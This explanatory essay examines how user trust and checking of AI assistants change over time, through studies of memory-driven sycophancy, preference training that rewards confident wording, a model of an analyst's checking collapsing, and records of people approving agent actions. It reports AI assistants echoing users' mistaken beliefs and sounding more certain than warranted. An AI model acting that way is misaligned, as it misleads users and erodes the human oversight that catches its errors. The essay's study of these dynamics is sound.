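The memory systems often recorded what the user believed and dropped the assistant's objection. On moral questions, Mem0's rate was 42% when the assistant criticised the mistake but the user didn't back down, and 7% when the user admitted the mistake. Replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation cut the rate from 41% to 13%, which is good evidence that the note-taking causes much of the problem. Memory also helped when the user was right. On moral questions that models had first got wrong, the user's correct beliefs, stored by Mem0, led them to the right answer 87% of the time.

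The small effect on science questions is more relevant to the analyst, since her figures also have definite answers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates. The researchers gave 18 models stored memories about a user, then asked questions that called for an objective answer, and the median model failed on about 97% of them. But they had used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a failure if any one of three replies deferred too much to the user. Even GPT-5.2, the best of the 18, failed on 59% by that standard. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so memory seems to cause many of them, but the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

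All three studies measured agreement, not whether the models sounded more confident. The information they stored was what users believed about the world or about themselves. For trust and confidence to reinforce each other, a different kind of stored information, such as a note that the analyst is happy with the assistant's figures, would have to make the assistant stop hedging. None of the studies tested a note like that.

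More agreement could still strengthen the loop while the assistant's confidence stays the same. Suppose the analyst once mentioned that a company's financial year ends in June, when it ends in September. If the assistant stores this and picks its figures to match, the next brief will contain errors that fit what she believes. She would be less likely to notice these than an odd-looking number, so she would catch fewer errors and trust the assistant more. Agreement may also raise trust directly. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the AI, their preference for it and their dependence on it.

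### Across training

Developers have often trained assistants on human preferences, by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score R. For a question x with a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, training minimises

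$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. If people tend to choose answers that sound sure, the reward model learns to score those answers higher, and the assistant learns to sound sure.

Even a slight preference for confident answers could have a large effect. Suppose people can't tell which of two answers is right and choose the more confident one 53% of the time. The formula then scores the confident answer higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the penalty has weight β, the optimal strategy is to multiply the odds of the confident answer by exp(0.12/β). With β = 0.05, an assistant that used to write each answer half the time would write the confident one 92% of the time. Real training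 doesn't reach this optimum exactly, but it can turn a slight preference among raters into a much stronger tendency in the assistant.

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a similar amplification in a very different task. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The right answer was "more sad" half the time, but people chose it 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their judgments chose it 65% of the time.

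The researchers traced this to inconsistent human answers. When they trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad", it reproduced that bias. When the labels were random apart from the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. This is a bad sign for preference training, because people who can't check two answers will also choose between them inconsistently, and a slight preference for confident wording may then be the most regular pattern in their choices.

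The bias then passed back to people. Fifty new participants judged faces and saw the network's answer after each judgment. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no rise. In a separate task with moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the machine's influence wasn't harmful in itself.

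This is the best experimental evidence that people can pass an error to an AI and get it back larger. But Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the people it had influenced, so they didn't show that the error would keep growing. They also measured a bias about faces, not the AI's confidence.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence about confidence. The researchers attached random confidence scores to two copies of the same answer, between 7 and 10 on one and between 0 and 3 on the other. The reward models they tested consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the answer. The researchers also compared two language models' stated confidence on common-sense questions before and after preference training. It was fairly spread out before training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

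This doesn't prove that people had rewarded high confidence scores, because preference data rarely contain them, as Leng and colleagues point out. The reward models had probably learned to score confident text higher and extended this to numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models express uncertainty, describes a more natural test that used wording. Reward models gave plain statements higher scores than emphatic ones, and gave hedged statements negative scores. Participants in Rathi and colleagues' study also relied most on plain statements.

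Leng and colleagues showed that developers can fix some of this. In one of their methods, the reward model scores the answer without its stated confidence, which gives r̂. The assistant then receives

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2. High confidence therefore earns more when the answer is better than average and less when it is worse. Both this method and another that retrains the reward model improved calibration in two small models, with about the same accuracy as ordinary preference training or better.

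But preference training doesn't always make calibration worse. The same review cites a 2023 study in which preference training improved the calibration of the confidence that models stated in numbers, but worsened the calibration of the probabilities they gave to their own words. Leng and colleagues' models were also small and are now old, so their results may not apply to the analyst's assistant.

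Newer training often replaces human ratings with a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, regardless of tone. This can cause overconfidence without any user trust. If an assistant has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and answering "I don't know" earns nothing, so it should always guess.

Rewarding calibration alone would be worse, because an assistant could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a scheme that avoids this by combining a fixed reward for right answers with the Brier score. In a simple version, the reward is z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the chance of being right is p, the assistant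 does best by stating c = p, which gives an average reward of p². The assistant is therefore rewarded both for stating its confidence honestly and for being right more often. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that the developers of leading models don't document their reward functions, so it's hard to know whether commercial assistants learn from anything like this.

Training is therefore the best-supported way that human approval can raise a model's confidence, but one analyst has almost no influence on it. Raising confidence this way would take many users who trust their assistants, check little and give good ratings to confident errors, and a developer who trains on those ratings. Each step is plausible, but none of the studies here followed the full cycle.

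The evidence that a single user's trust makes a model more confident over a few months is weak. Memory can make some models agree with her more, but its effect on their confidence is unknown, and the small studies of single conversations give no good reason to expect confidence to rise as she accepts more answers. The best working assumption is that the analyst's trust doesn't change how sure her assistant sounds. Its tone may still change suddenly when the vendor releases a new version, whatever she thinks of the old one.

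## The loop as a dynamical system

If the analyst's trust doesn't make her assistant sound surer, a shorter loop remains between her trust and her checking. Some evidence supports each link, but it doesn't show where the loop ends up. She might settle into checking slightly too little, or she might stop checking altogether. To find out which, we need a dynamical system, meaning a rule for calculating next week's trust and checking from this week's.

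### Earlier models of changing trust

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had people run a simulated pasteurization plant with three automatic controllers, which they could replace with manual control. Lee and his supervisor, Moray, described the results with a time-series model, which predicts a quantity partly from its own recent values. Use of a controller depended on people's trust in it, their confidence in their own manual control, and their personal bias for or against automation. The model explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in controller use. A fault lowered trust gradually, over several trials.

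In another of Lee's experiments, people monitored controllers more often when they distrusted them. This is the link from trust to checking, but the time-series model predicted only whether people used a controller, not how closely they monitored it.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, added a rule for what people can see. Let B be a person's belief about how capable the automation is, and C its true capability. While its performance is visible, belief moves towards the truth:

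$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b_1}\,(C_{n-1} - B_{n-1}).$$

While its performance is hidden, belief drifts back towards its starting value, B₀:

$$B_n = B_{n-1} + \frac{1}{b_0}\,(B_0 - B_{n-1}).$$

Trust follows belief with a delay, and people switch between automatic and manual control when the difference between their trust and their self-confidence gets large enough.

Gao and Lee compared this model with data from 24 people who ran a similar plant, using 28 trials of four minutes each. The model explained 74% to 79% of the variation in reliance, but they had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data. The experiment hardly tested the rule for hidden performance, which is the rule that matters most for an analyst who has stopped opening filings. Changing b₀ improved the fit by 5% in one of the four conditions and not at all in the others, probably because every trial began under automatic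 control, so people could always see how well it worked.

Gao and Lee also simulated automation that people can judge only while they are using it. After a fault, the simulated operators switched to manual control and couldn't see that the automation had recovered, so they were slow to return to it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* analyses a related problem, in which a decision-maker finds out whether a machine was right only if they act. They may keep doubting the machine forever or wrongly conclude that it is the better judge.

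de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, describe trust over months or years. Their central idea is relationship equity, a running total of good and bad experiences with a teammate. A team with a large positive balance can absorb a failure, and it needs fewer formal rules about who checks whose work. Both effects would strengthen the loop, because a long clean record would reduce checking and also soften the blow when an error turned up. Yet de Visser and colleagues assume that feedback between teammates reduces miscalibration overall. They fitted the theory to no data, and they write that it isn't yet ready to run on a computer.

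Two models from 2026 deal with checking directly. In *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026), people check less as an assistant seems more reliable, and they update their estimate of its error rate by the same kind of weighted average as the ideal learner of Biswas and colleagues. But they see a correct explanation after every case, so they learn of the assistant's errors even when they didn't check. Their estimate therefore moves towards the true error rate, and the loop never starts.

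*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Ahana Biswas, 2026; a different Biswas led the study of belief updates) assumes the opposite. Its simulated users learn whether an answer is right only when they verify it. Otherwise, they get a weaker and more favorable signal. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users verified 29% of the time. When seeing colleagues accept unchecked answers made users more inclined to do the same, verification fell as low as 0.2%.

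### A small model of the analyst's loop

None of these models includes an assistant whose wording affects how hard people check. The model below does, but it is only an illustration assembled from published parts, and nobody has fitted it to data.

Suppose a share q of the assistant's drafts contain one serious error, and the analyst believes the share is e. In Lijo's checking model, the best effort catches a share 1 − q†/e of the errors, where q† is the checking threshold. Now let confident wording make each draft seem m times safer than her experience suggests, so that she checks as if the error rate were e/m. If m is 1, the wording has no effect. Her catch rate is then

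$$s(e) = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{m q^\dagger}{e} & \text{if } e > m q^\dagger, \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

She finds errors in a share q·s of the drafts. A draft with an error she missed looks the same to her as a correct one, so she counts it as a success, and her apparent error rate is q·s instead of q. Each week, she moves her belief some fraction α of the way towards it:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \alpha\,[\,q\,s(e_t) - e_t\,].$$

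This is Gao and Lee's rule for visible performance, with the apparent error rate in place of the true one.

Her belief stops changing when e = q·s(e). One such resting point is e = 0. If she thinks there are no errors, she doesn't look for any and so finds none. Any others must satisfy

$$e^2 - q e + m q q^\dagger = 0, \qquad e = \frac{q \pm \sqrt{q^2 - 4 m q q^\dagger}}{2}.$$

These solutions exist only if q is at least 4m·q†. The higher one is stable because, if her belief slips a little below it, she still finds enough errors to bring it back up. The lower one is a tipping point. Above it, her belief climbs towards the higher solution, and below it, her belief falls until she stops checking. The state with no checking is always stable, because once her belief is below m·q†, she finds nothing that could raise it.

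The table uses Lijo's example, in which q† is 0.85%, and sets m to 1. The last column applies to an analyst who starts out checking carefully.

| True error rate (q) | Belief while checking | Tipping point | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.94% | 0.94% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 4% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 3% | none | none | 3% |
| 2% | none | none | 2% |

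(In the first three rows, the last two columns match because the two solutions always add up to q.)

At an error rate of 10%, the loop does very little harm to someone who starts wary. She slightly underestimates the error rate, and errors escape in 0.94% of drafts, compared with 0.85% if her estimate were right. But if something pushes her estimate below 0.94%, she stops checking and errors escape in the full 10% of drafts. A new user who starts with an estimate that low never begins checking. Jones and colleagues found that people readily follow a language model from the first conversation, which makes this a real possibility, although their experiments couldn't show whether anyone's trust was that extreme.

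At a 3% error rate, her checking always collapses, however wary she is at first. It would still be worthwhile, since the best effort is about 6 minutes a draft and catches 72% of errors. The same problem occurs at every error rate between 0.85% and 3.4%, where checking is worthwhile but doesn't turn up enough errors to keep her doing it.

So a better assistant can lead to worse finished work. If an upgrade cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%, the share of drafts that go out with an error eventually rises from 0.94% to 3%. If she knew the true error rate, that share would stay at 0.85%.

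The collapse can also look like a levelling-off. Suppose the analyst starts out believing the error rate is 10% when it is really 3%, and each week she closes a tenth of the gap between her belief and the apparent error rate. Her belief takes about 44 weeks to fall to 2% and another 36 to fall to 1.2%, because in that range it is only slightly above the apparent rate. She stops checking only about eight weeks later. The number of weeks depends on the learning speed, which is invented, but the long plateau before the final drop doesn't.

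### What confident wording adds

Confident wording lowers the catch rate at every level of belief, and the loop magnifies the effect. At a true error rate of 10%, raising m from 1 to 2 raises the share of drafts that go out with an error from 0.94% to 2.2%. If her belief stayed fixed at 10%, the share would be 1.7%. The other 0.5 points arise because she finds fewer errors and so trusts the assistant more. When m passes about 2.9, the checking state disappears and the full 10% of drafts go out with an error.

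Nobody has measured m. Someone who took the overconfident AI in Li, Yang and colleagues' photo experiment at face value would expect errors in 20% of answers instead of 30%, so m would be 1.5. Someone who did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol on Sánchez's finance questions would expect errors in 1.5% of answers instead of about 17%, so m would be about 11. These estimates are probably too high for experienced users, because people can learn to discount an AI's confidence when they see the right answers. They also don't apply directly to the analyst, whose assistant gives no percentages. An m of 3 is possible, but it is a guess.

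A temporary rise in m can have a lasting effect. Say the true error rate is 10% and a new version of the assistant drops its hedges, which raises m from 1 to 4. Her checking begins to collapse. If the vendor restores the hedges before her belief falls below 0.94%, she recovers. If the vendor restores them later, her checking doesn't recover, because she no longer finds the errors that would make her suspicious. A few months of unusually easy filings could have the same effect.

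### When missed errors come to light

So far, an error that the analyst misses disappears for good. In practice, a client may phone or a colleague may notice. Let a be the share of missed errors that she later hears about. Her apparent error rate becomes

$$q\,[\,s + a(1-s)\,].$$

If she has stopped checking, s is zero and she hears about errors in a share a·q of drafts. Her belief then rises towards a·q. She starts checking again if this takes it above m·q†, so the no-checking state disappears when

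$$a > \frac{m q^\dagger}{q}.$$

When m is 1, that means 8.5% of missed errors if the true error rate is 10%, and 28% if it is 3%.

The more accurate the assistant, the larger the share of its errors that other people must report before she starts checking again. To believe that the error rate is above 0.85%, she has to hear about more than 8.5 errors in every 1,000 drafts. An assistant with a 10% error rate makes 100 errors in that many drafts, while one with a 3% error rate makes only 30. At an error rate of 1%, people would have to report 85% of the errors. Below 0.85%, no amount of reporting would restart her checking, and she would be right not to check.

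She also loses less by not checking the better assistant. By Lijo's formula for someone who has wrongly stopped checking, the loss is about 41 minutes a draft at an error rate of 10% and 6 minutes at 3%. So an organization that can't supply enough feedback for the better assistant may still be better off with it than with a worse one that nobody checks. The people who lose by switching to it are mainly those who were checking the worse one properly.

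It takes less feedback to keep people checking than to get them to start again. At an error rate of 3%, a wary analyst can keep checking indefinitely if about 12% of her missed errors come to light. If she has already stopped, 28% must come to light before she resumes. When the share is between those figures, two people with the same assistant, job and clients could end up behaving very differently, depending on whether they were checking at the start.

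Confident wording increases the required share, which is proportional to m. When m is 3, the required share is 25.5% at an error rate of 10% and 85% at an error rate of 3%.

A client noticed one of the roughly fifteen wrong figures that the analyst sent out in her first seven weeks, or about 7%. If errors in drafts came to light at that rate, the no-checking state would persist even at an error rate of 10%. The client's call also has to change the analyst's belief. If she attributes the error to bad luck, *a* is effectively zero.

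### Does she really count missed errors as successes?

The loop depends on this assumption more than on any other. If the analyst knew that her checks caught only half the errors, she could double the error rate she observed to get the true one. Her belief would settle at q, and she would keep checking whenever it was worthwhile.

People are probably somewhere in between. Think of the catch rate s as the share of drafts that she checks well enough to expose any error. Suppose she gives the remaining drafts a weight w when she tallies the assistant's record, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them all as successes. Her apparent error rate is then

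$$\frac{q s}{s + w(1-s)},$$

and checking can last if

$$q \ge m q^\dagger\,(1+\sqrt{w})^2.$$

With a weight of 1, this gives the earlier condition, 4m·q†, or 3.4% when m is 1. With a weight of 0, it gives m·q†, or 0.85%. A weight of just one quarter raises the requirement to 1.9%, so the loop can cause trouble even if she is only partly naive.

There is no good measurement of w. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the results without feedback were flat, which suggests a low value and fits Gao and Lee's rule for hidden performance. But Jones and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people adapted to human advisors without feedback, for instance when the advice was much less accurate than their own guesses. If w were close to zero over months of work, most of the results above would not hold.

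### Luck and unequal learning

The model follows average results, but real records vary by chance, which matters a lot near the tipping point. Suppose the true error rate is 4% and the analyst checks ten drafts a week, again closing a tenth of the gap each week. On average, her belief stays at 2.8%. But eight weeks in a row without finding an error would take it below the tipping point of 1.2%, and the chance of that is about 17% in any eight weeks that start with her belief at 2.8%. At an error rate of 10%, it would take 22 clean weeks, which practically never happens.

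A lucky find can bring someone back above the tipping point if she is just below it and still checking a little. Once she has stopped checking completely, only luck from outside can help. Over a long enough time, chance therefore makes people more likely to end up not checking at all than the average results suggest.

People also learn faster from errors than from successes. If an error has r times the effect of a success, the checking state survives down to an error rate of roughly 4m·q†/r. For the people who worked with Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI, r was about 1.6, which would lower the limit from 3.4% to 2.1%. It would also reduce the share of missed errors that must come to light, from 8.5% to about 5% at an error rate of 10%, and from 28% to about 18% at 3%. But without outside feedback, the no-checking state remains stable however large r is.

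Biswas and colleagues' data raise a different problem, because 76% of people's reported beliefs changed by less than five percentage points after feedback, and most of those didn't change at all. If people simply learn half as fast as an ideal learner, the loop takes longer to settle but has the same resting points. But it is unclear whether anyone's beliefs are precise enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.94% from one of 0.85%. An analyst is more likely to think that the assistant "sometimes gets things wrong" or "is basically always right", and to stop checking when she moves from the first view to the second. The loop could then still have a tipping point, but its exact value would be meaningless.

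### Other ways of checking

The collapse at a 3% error rate happens only if checking effort falls gradually. Someone like Lijo's AI reviewer checks either everything or nothing. If she starts by checking everything, she sees the true error rate and continues for as long as that rate justifies a full check. She never goes through the stage where partial checks produce a misleadingly clean record. Anyone who starts with too much trust still gets stuck in the no-checking state, but careful people don't drift into it.

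A different search curve can remove the trap altogether. Lijo also tried a curve on which the first few seconds are extremely productive, as when a glance is enough to spot a negative revenue figure (a Weibull curve with shape 0.5). A short look is then worthwhile at any believed error rate above zero. For very small e, with m at 1, the best catch rate is about e/(2q†), so the apparent error rate is

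$$q\,s \approx \frac{q}{2q^\dagger}\,e.$$

If q is more than 1.7% (twice q†), this is larger than e. A trusting analyst would then find more errors than she expected, and her belief would rise. At an error rate of 3%, she would settle at a belief of about 0.95% and catch about 32% of errors, compared with 55% if her belief were right. The loop would still make her check too little, but she wouldn't stop checking entirely.

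The more realistic curve depends on the kind of error. A glance can expose a negative revenue figure, but not an operating income that is off by one year. If her checks can never expose half the errors and she doesn't realise this, those errors never enter her record, and the model behaves as if the error rate were half as high. Checking then lasts only if the true rate is at least 6.8%. At 10%, her believed error rate would settle at 3.9%, and she would send out an error in 6.1% of drafts. Some programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were in this position, because they ran tests that couldn't have revealed the defect.

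### When the error rate changes

The model also keeps q constant, which is reasonable for one assistant doing the same work. But as the analyst comes to trust the assistant, she may give it harder tasks, such as interpreting footnotes. Its error rate would then rise while she was checking less, and she could infer little about the new work from its success on easier tasks.

Developers may also respond to checking. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, model a repeated game in which developers choose whether to pay for safety and users choose how often to monitor them. Suppose a developer earns 4 units each round a user adopts its system, safety costs 1 unit a round, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.5. If users never check, an unsafe developer earns 3.5 a round and a safe one earns 3. If users check and leave after one bad round, the unsafe developer earns 3.5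 once and then nothing, an average of 0.35 over ten rounds.

In their simulations, the market ended up in one of three states: safe systems that people used, unsafe systems that people used, or unsafe systems that people avoided. The first state required penalties larger than the cost of safety, and monitoring cheap enough for users to do at least occasionally. The game models whether developers follow safety rules, not how often an assistant copies a wrong number, and one analyst's checking wouldn't influence a large vendor. But if users across the whole market checked less, q could rise, and the constant-q model would then understate the harm.

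### One user or many

Biswas's simulation shows what can happen to a tipping point when users differ. If all her simulated users were identical and there were very many of them, the share u who accept answers unchecked would satisfy

$$u = \sigma\bigl(\theta(\lambda u - c)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where λ is the pull of seeing others skip verification, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how consistently people choose the better option. Two stable outcomes are possible only if θλ is more than 4, and even then only for some values of c. Biswas's full simulation had 400 users with different abilities, and θλ reached 6. Yet verification declined smoothly as λ rose, and it made no difference whether the users started out trusting or wary, even when she tripled θ.

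Some of that smoothness comes from assumptions that the analyst's model lacks. Biswas's users choose partly at random, so most of them occasionally verify an answer even when they expect it to be right. Those checks can move them out of the no-checking state. The tipping point in her model comes from social pressure rather than missed errors.

But differences between people would blur the analyst's tipping point in the same way. Someone with high stakes has a low q† and may never stop checking, while a colleague who finds confident prose persuasive may stop within weeks. Across a few hundred such people, the total amount of checking would decline gradually, even if those who stop do so quite suddenly. A slow rise in approvals across a company's users would therefore fit the model, but it would fit just as well with people slowly getting used to a tool that works. To tell these explanations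 apart, researchers would have to follow individual users and know how many errors there were to find.

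## What records of long use show

If the analyst's firm logged the share of the assistant's figures she accepted, it would see approval rise from 96% in the first fortnight to 100% in the third. If she rejects only figures she finds to be wrong, the share rejected is $q \times s$, where $q$ is the true error rate and $s$ is her chance of catching an error. A fall in either one raises approval, so rising approval doesn't show that trust is misplaced unless somebody also knows how many errors there were to catch.

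Few studies last long enough to show any change. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions cover a single session. The longer records come mainly from coding tools and cars. Some follow the same people over time, and one experiment planted a known error, but none does both over months.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

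Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026 it asked permission for each action by default, though users could switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common. New users stopped Claude partway through in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.)

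Anthropic reads this shift as a change of strategy. New users review each step before it happens, so they rarely need to stop Claude in the middle. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users scrutinize Claude at different points, but not necessarily less. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that some of the shift may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

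But interruptions could also rise while people object less often overall. Suppose three actions in each turn need permission, and a new user rejects 3% of the requests, the average rate Anthropic reported later. She then rejects something in about 9% of turns and interrupts in 5%, so she objects in up to 14%. Once she switches to full auto-approval, she has no requests to reject and can object only by interrupting. If she now interrupts 9% of turns, her interruptions have nearly doubled, but the share of turns in which she objects has fallen from as much as 14% to 9%. The figure of three requests per turn is invented, so the calculation shows only that interruptions are a poor measure of how often people object unless rejections are counted too.

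People often interrupt Claude for reasons other than catching a mistake. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session with Claude. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so they may have been right to step in less. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have missed the same errors that the staff missed.

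### A dangerous command among the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The company was justifying its decision to replace the prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to make human review look bad.

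A 97% approval rate could be sensible, because most commands are routine. The 3% that users reject are probably not mostly dangerous commands, since dangerous commands seem much rarer than that. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer a different one.

The 97% also covers only the prompts that people had not turned off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

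Anthropic's experiment is much more informative than these rates, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous. They hired 1,053 paid testers for what they described as a coding study. Partway through each session, they replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Only six testers refused a command that the check would have let through.

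The testers also caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check's catch rate stayed about the same.

Each tester saw exactly one planted command, so a falling error rate can't explain the drop, as it could in a usage log. Fatigue could still explain it. So could the mix of testers, because those who click quickly see more prompts in a session. Unless the researchers chose the planted command's position at random, careless people may be overrepresented among the late cases.

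The testers may also have learned something reasonable. If the ideal learner of Biswas and colleagues started out believing that 10% of prompts are dangerous, with the weight of ten past observations, fifty harmless prompts would lower her estimate to 1.7%. She could then reasonably read less carefully, but only if she had read those fifty prompts. If she had approved them unread and still counted them as harmless, she would have made the mistake that drives the loop.

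The 13.6% is probably too low for people doing their own work. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, and the code wasn't theirs, so a wrong approval would have had little effect on them. It is also unknown whether they would have started the next day back at 17%. If so, the drop comes from long sessions and is not the lasting change that the loop would produce.

### Reviewers compared with their earlier selves

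Anthropic's figures on auto-approval compare heavy users of the tool with light users. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) instead compares the same people at different times. It uses public activity from January to July 2025 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The sample is 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

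The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and stayed the same for the rest. Among the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.8% in the last tenth, with a few dips in between.

A straight line fitted this rise better than a series of sudden steps did. This is compatible with the tipping point in the model of the analyst's loop, where checking collapses after a long plateau, because the pooled rate would still climb smoothly if different reviewers stopped checking at different times. Detecting a collapse requires looking at each reviewer separately, and 121 of the 173 had fewer than 50 reviews, too few to distinguish a sudden change from chance.

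The design rules out some other explanations. Every reviewer contributes to every tenth, so the rise can't come from strict reviewers dropping out partway. Approval of human-written code showed no trend over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The rise also remained when the researchers allowed for the size of each code change.

It is much harder to rule out the possibility that the AI's code got better. The share of reviews that didn't end in approval fell from 72.1% to 57.2%, or by about a fifth. By the formula above, either reviewers caught a fifth fewer problems or the agents' code contained a fifth fewer. The second is easy to believe because coding agents were improving quickly in 2025.

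Yu and colleagues found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval even after they controlled for the date, while the date itself predicted almost nothing. If better agents alone explained the rise in approval, the date should have predicted it. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but the evidence is limited because experience and date rise together for every reviewer and are hard to separate. Reviewers could also have learned to give the agents clearer instructions, in which case the code would have improved with their experience and justified their growing approval.

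The researchers say they can't rule out that the code improved, and that the best test would be to count the defects found after approval, which their dataset doesn't record. In the last tenth, reviewers still approved fewer than half of the changes, so most of them were far from approving everything, even if their standards had slipped.

### Drivers on camera

Cameras let researchers observe attention directly instead of inferring it from approvals. For *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues filmed 29 Boston-area drivers who each used a Volvo for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controls the speed and steers within the lane, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. The researchers measured how much of the time drivers were doing something else with their eyes and hands, such as holding a phone or eating.

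Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. Groups A and B had ten people each, and group C had nine. The table compares the first two weeks with the last two.

| Group | Distracted while driving unassisted | Distracted with Pilot Assist on | Total hours with Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% → 16.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% | 1.6 → 1.0 |
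| B | 12.8% → 9.6% | 7.4% → 24.7% | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% → 18.7% | 31.8% → 33.7% | 18.0 → 7.9 |

Groups A and B behaved as the loop predicts. At first they were less distracted with the automation on than without it, as if they were monitoring it. By the second half of the month, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled, while their distraction when driving unassisted had changed much less. The software didn't change within either group, so improvements to it are unlikely to explain the increase.

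The 24.7% figure comes from very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about 36 minutes, so the figure represents about nine minutes of distraction. Nearly all of that was things like eating and grooming, and a couple of long meals at the wheel could account for much of it. In group A, the overall rise in distraction fell just short of statistical significance. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives the better-known finding that drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist. That finding comes from an earlier analysis of group A, so it isn't independent support.

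Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its drivers drove far more on highways and used Pilot Assist for about two hours each in the first two weeks, compared with 10 to 15 minutes each in the other groups. They may have gone through the same change within days, which a two-week average would hide. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), also suggests that heavy exposure on suitable roads may explain the early distraction.

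But group C also had newer software and different training. The researchers had stressed the system's limits to the first two groups and its benefits to group C. If that training made group C's drivers trust the system highly from day one, they would resemble the user in the model who starts below the tipping point and never begins checking. With nine drivers and so many differences between the groups, there's no way to tell which explanation is right.

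All three groups used Pilot Assist for fewer hours in the second half of the month. A measure of trust based on hours of use would have shown trust falling while groups A and B were paying less attention to the road.

A second driving study shows how a measure of safety can improve while attention gets worse. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot before and drove a Tesla for a month. Autopilot measured attention by whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the wheel. If the driver wasn't, it displayed a reminder, followed by escalating alarms.

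Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but escalations fell by 64% because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. Yet in the seconds around each reminder, they spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things and driving with both hands off the wheel. Someone who looked only at escalations would have thought the drivers were becoming more careful. People could easily start approving an AI's permission prompts in the same way, just to clear them.

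The study had only 14 participants, and one of them caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, in which Autopilot shut itself off for the rest of the trip. The researchers also observed attention only around the time of the reminders. Still, they followed the same people in the same car and watched what they did, which is more than most records of AI use offer.

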